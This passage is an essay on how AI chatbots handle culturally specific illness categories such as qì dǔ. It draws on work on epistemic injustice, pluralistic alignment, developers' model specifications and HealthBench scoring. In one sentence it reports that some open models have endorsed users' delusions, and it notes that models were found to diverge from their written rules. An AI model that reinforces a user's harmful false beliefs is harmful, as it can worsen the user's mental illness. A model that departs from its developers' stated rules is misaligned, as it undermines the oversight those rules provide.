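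The case of the woman with *qì dǔ* fits neither kind neatly. A model doesn't dislike Mandarin speakers in a way that would count as prejudice in Fricker's sense, though its developers or the people who compared its answers might. The woman also has a concept for her illness, which the listener lacks. Kristie Dotson's "contributory injustice" is closer, since it occurs when listeners persist in using their own inadequate concepts although they could get better ones from the people they are listening to.

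Giorgia Pozzi worries about what she calls "automated hermeneutical appropriation". Her example is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. As Hummel explains her concern, an AI system can create meanings that distort and displace those of the people involved. A patient may say she is in pain, but the conversation becomes about her score. The equivalent here would be a record in which "panic disorder" has replaced the sister, the funeral and the blockage.

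Hummel accepts that such injustice probably happens in medicine but thinks that people who allege it must show two things, one of which is that it is present. A listener may have good grounds for giving someone's testimony less weight, so doing so is not an injustice in itself. In an example he quotes from Morten Byskov, airline passengers have a deep interest in a safe flight, but nobody wrongs them by not asking them how to fly the plane. Clinicians who defer too readily to a computer are making an error, but it need not come from prejudice.

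One must also show that the injustice makes the system undesirable on balance. Medical ethics recognises several principles, and none always overrides the others. For example, a hospital may let a competent patient refuse chemotherapy even though the refusal will harm her. Hummel argues that better care could similarly outweigh some epistemic injustice in principle. Awais Aftab, a psychiatrist he cites, objects to this framing because he considers epistemic justice part of good care, not something to be weighed against it.

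NarxCare meets Hummel's standard. In one validation study, patients whom a component of the system had flagged too readily were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. These patients knew something relevant about themselves, their scores were wrong, and clinicians in practice had to use the scores.

Hummel's demand is easier to meet for illness categories if one asks exactly what the person knows. The woman does not know whether her arteries are narrow, so a model does not wrong her by giving more weight to a heart tracing than to her opinion. But she is the best authority on when the tightness comes, what she takes it to mean and what she hopes for. A model that discards those facts leaves out knowledge relevant to her care. Goel and colleagues found replies that discarded such facts by replacing a writer's worry about rent with the writer's immigration status.

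The claim that better care outweighs the loss also needs evidence. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, rewriting patients' accounts in clinical language raised accuracy, but step-by-step reasoning raised it about as much without discarding anything. The gain in accuracy can hardly justify a loss that wasn't needed to achieve it.

Hummel sees a difficulty in his own position. People with fibromyalgia have pain that established tests do not detect, so requiring established kinds of evidence will always count against them. Deciding what counts as evidence can therefore be unjust. Scoring a model only on its diagnoses raises the same problem for *qì dǔ*. Hummel concludes that we should treat standards of evidence as provisional, not that we can do without them.

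### Four replies to one message

A developer has to turn all this into instructions for a model. They could choose among at least four policies for responding to the woman's message about *qì dǔ* and her tight chest.

| Policy | What the reply would do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | List heart disease, panic and grief as possible causes and say when to see a doctor | She ignores advice that seems to concern someone else's problem |
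| Answer within the local category | Explain how grief can block *qì* and suggest ways to release it | She stays at home with a heart attack |
| Give both | Set the medical and the Chinese accounts side by side | She gets a long reply with no guidance on which account to act on |
| Ask first | Ask what she thinks is wrong and what she wants | She needed an ambulance, or never writes back |

Translating her complaint into biomedical terms protects her best against a dangerous disease, but only if she follows the advice. She might not if she has already decided that her trouble is grief and the reply reads like a medical leaflet.

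Answering within the category may fit her understanding perfectly, but it can also stereotype her, since Mandarin speakers use the phrase without holding any theory of *qì*. Answering this way is riskier if she says that her sister's spirit is pressing on her chest. In many communities this is an ordinary thing to say after a death, but in another person it could be a delusion.

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, describe what is at stake if translating into biomedical categories is a choice of values. A psychiatrist can acknowledge how much a delusion matters to the patient, test it against reality, change the subject or play along. Playing along generally does harm, but the other responses can each be right for some patients. In their example, a man with paranoid schizophrenia writes that a cartel is after him. Advice to go into hiding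 would suit most people who wrote that sentence, but it would make him worse.

The same reply about the spirit could therefore be polite to one woman but reinforce another's delusion, and some open models have endorsed delusions. Garcia and colleagues point out that a chatbot lacks the history, tone of voice and other cues that a psychiatrist would use to tell the two cases apart. Van der Boor and van der Boor warn of the opposite error, in which an AI system labels a local expression of grief as psychosis, a clinician accepts the label, and the patient may be given needless medication or admitted to hospital. They cite research in which reliance on automated advice made clinicians follow wrong recommendations 26 per cent more often.

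Giving both accounts may be less fair than it looks, because one has to come first and a frightened person may stop reading there. It can also suggest that only one can apply, when a bereaved woman with a blockage may also have angina.

Asking first is the best way to find out what she means. Garcia and colleagues note that a question is neither true nor false but can still be appropriate or inappropriate. A model can therefore ask about a spirit without asserting or denying that there is one. Asking delays help, which hardly matters for three weeks of poor sleep but could be fatal for someone with blue lips.

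The model can combine these policies to avoid part of the conflict, because it can give an emergency warning without a diagnosis. The reply could begin by telling her to call an ambulance now, whatever the cause, if the tightness is severe or won't go away, spreads to the arm or jaw, or comes with sweating or trouble breathing. It could then ask what she thinks brought on the *qì dǔ*. Putting survival ahead of understanding is a value judgement, but people would mostly accept it whether or not they believe in *qì*. The model would still have to decide what to say next if she has none of those signs and replies that she only wants the blockage to clear.

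### Pluralism and whose values to follow

Researchers on AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act on human values, have met a more general version of this problem. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user or developer selects. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

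Giving both accounts is an Overton policy on a small scale, and someone must still decide which accounts are reasonable enough to include. Asking first works best with a steerable model, because learning how the woman understands her illness is of little use if the model can't then use the category. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but poor for giving advice. About half of the primary care patients in Zimbabwe blamed a spiritual cause, so a model that matched them would offer a spiritual explanation to about half of patients, including some who had come about a debt.

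Shetty and colleagues (2025) later built *VITAL*, a benchmark of health situations where people's values differ, and found that existing techniques for pluralistic alignment did not accommodate the range of views well.

Pluralism also leaves open whose values should set the limits. Iason Gabriel addressed this question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishing a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as things an AI system could follow. These can conflict in a single message. The woman might ask for a herb to move her *qì*, intend to feel well enough for work, and have an interest in finding out that she has angina. Following her instructions favours the local category, but following her interests may favour translation.

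Gabriel thinks developers should look for principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements, rather than for one true morality to build in. He considers three ways to find such principles. Developers could look for points on which different traditions already agree, and a warning about heart attacks would probably qualify. They could ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Someone who could be either the woman with angina or the woman in mourning has reason to want both a warning and a question. Or they could let people vote. The result would then depend heavily on who had a vote, because in the survey by Bui and colleagues most of the anthropologists wanted medical answers to adapt to a culture and most of the doctors did not.

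### What developers already choose

OpenAI publishes its choices in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The current version, released on 29 October 2026, organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

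Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes faithfulness to intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", and a new subsection covers how a model should use context to work out what that is. Care includes attention to people's circumstances and to relevant social and professional norms. Much of this favours asking the woman what she means. But the norms conflict in her case, since her family may expect a ceremony and a doctor would expect an examination. Harm minimisation and honesty also favour the medical answer.

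Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. A worked example would help with a difficult case such as a message about a spirit and a tight chest.

Earlier changes suggest which beliefs OpenAI would not want its models to reinforce. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company extended its guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, asking models to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that are inaccurate or may do harm. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Mowshowitz finds the October 2026 version similar in philosophy to its predecessor, so these rules have probably survived in some form. They make sense for a man who thinks a cartel is after him. But they would have a model comfort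 a Khmer speaker who fears khyâl and set her explanation aside, unless it also recognised that her community shares the belief.

The Spec also lets OpenAI set the boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A hospital could therefore require its chatbot to translate patients' illness categories into biomedical ones. OpenAI has made that easier. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists healthcare configurations, introduced in November 2026, that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. This should improve answers to questions about angina. But someone had to choose what the index includes, and it probably doesn't include research on what *qì dǔ* means to the people who use the term.

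Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with answers given within a belief system. Such answers count as honest when the context makes the framework clear, so Claude may explain what a tarot card means without saying whether tarot works. The constitution calls for more care with alternative medicine because of the possible harm, not because the answer would be dishonest. It also says Claude should help people on their own terms and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. On this reading, Claude could explain *qì dǔ* in its own terms but should not stop at that explanation if the woman's heart may be in danger. The constitution leaves Claude to judge how far the possible harm should outweigh her own terms.

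Such documents state how developers intend their models to behave, but *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow these written rules, found significant gaps between the rules and the models' behavior. The documents also come from a narrow group. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI said it had consulted about 1,000 people and acknowledged that they did not yet represent a broad range of views.

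HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, turns such choices into numbers. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries to write more than 48,000 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for bad behaviour, and another model checks which criteria a reply meets. The score is the total points earned divided by the maximum possible.

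The people who wrote HealthBench's criteria came from a wide range of sixty countries, but they were all physicians. In Matlab, most lay women blamed malevolent spirits for dangerous bleeding, but none of the professionally trained birth attendants did. Doctors from different countries may likewise agree with each other more than with their own patients. HealthBench does well to reward models for asking about missing information, though a physician will naturally think first of clinical information.

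A reply's score depends on who writes the criteria. Suppose the criteria for the woman's message give 10 points for explaining when to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about breathlessness and 5 for suggesting a check-up. A reply that does all three scores 20 out of 20 without mentioning her sister. If a Mandarin speaker adds 5 points for asking what she has been holding in, the same reply scores 20 out of 25, or 80 per cent. Developers could test this by having patients and families add criteria to the existing conversations, then checking whether the models still rank in the same order.
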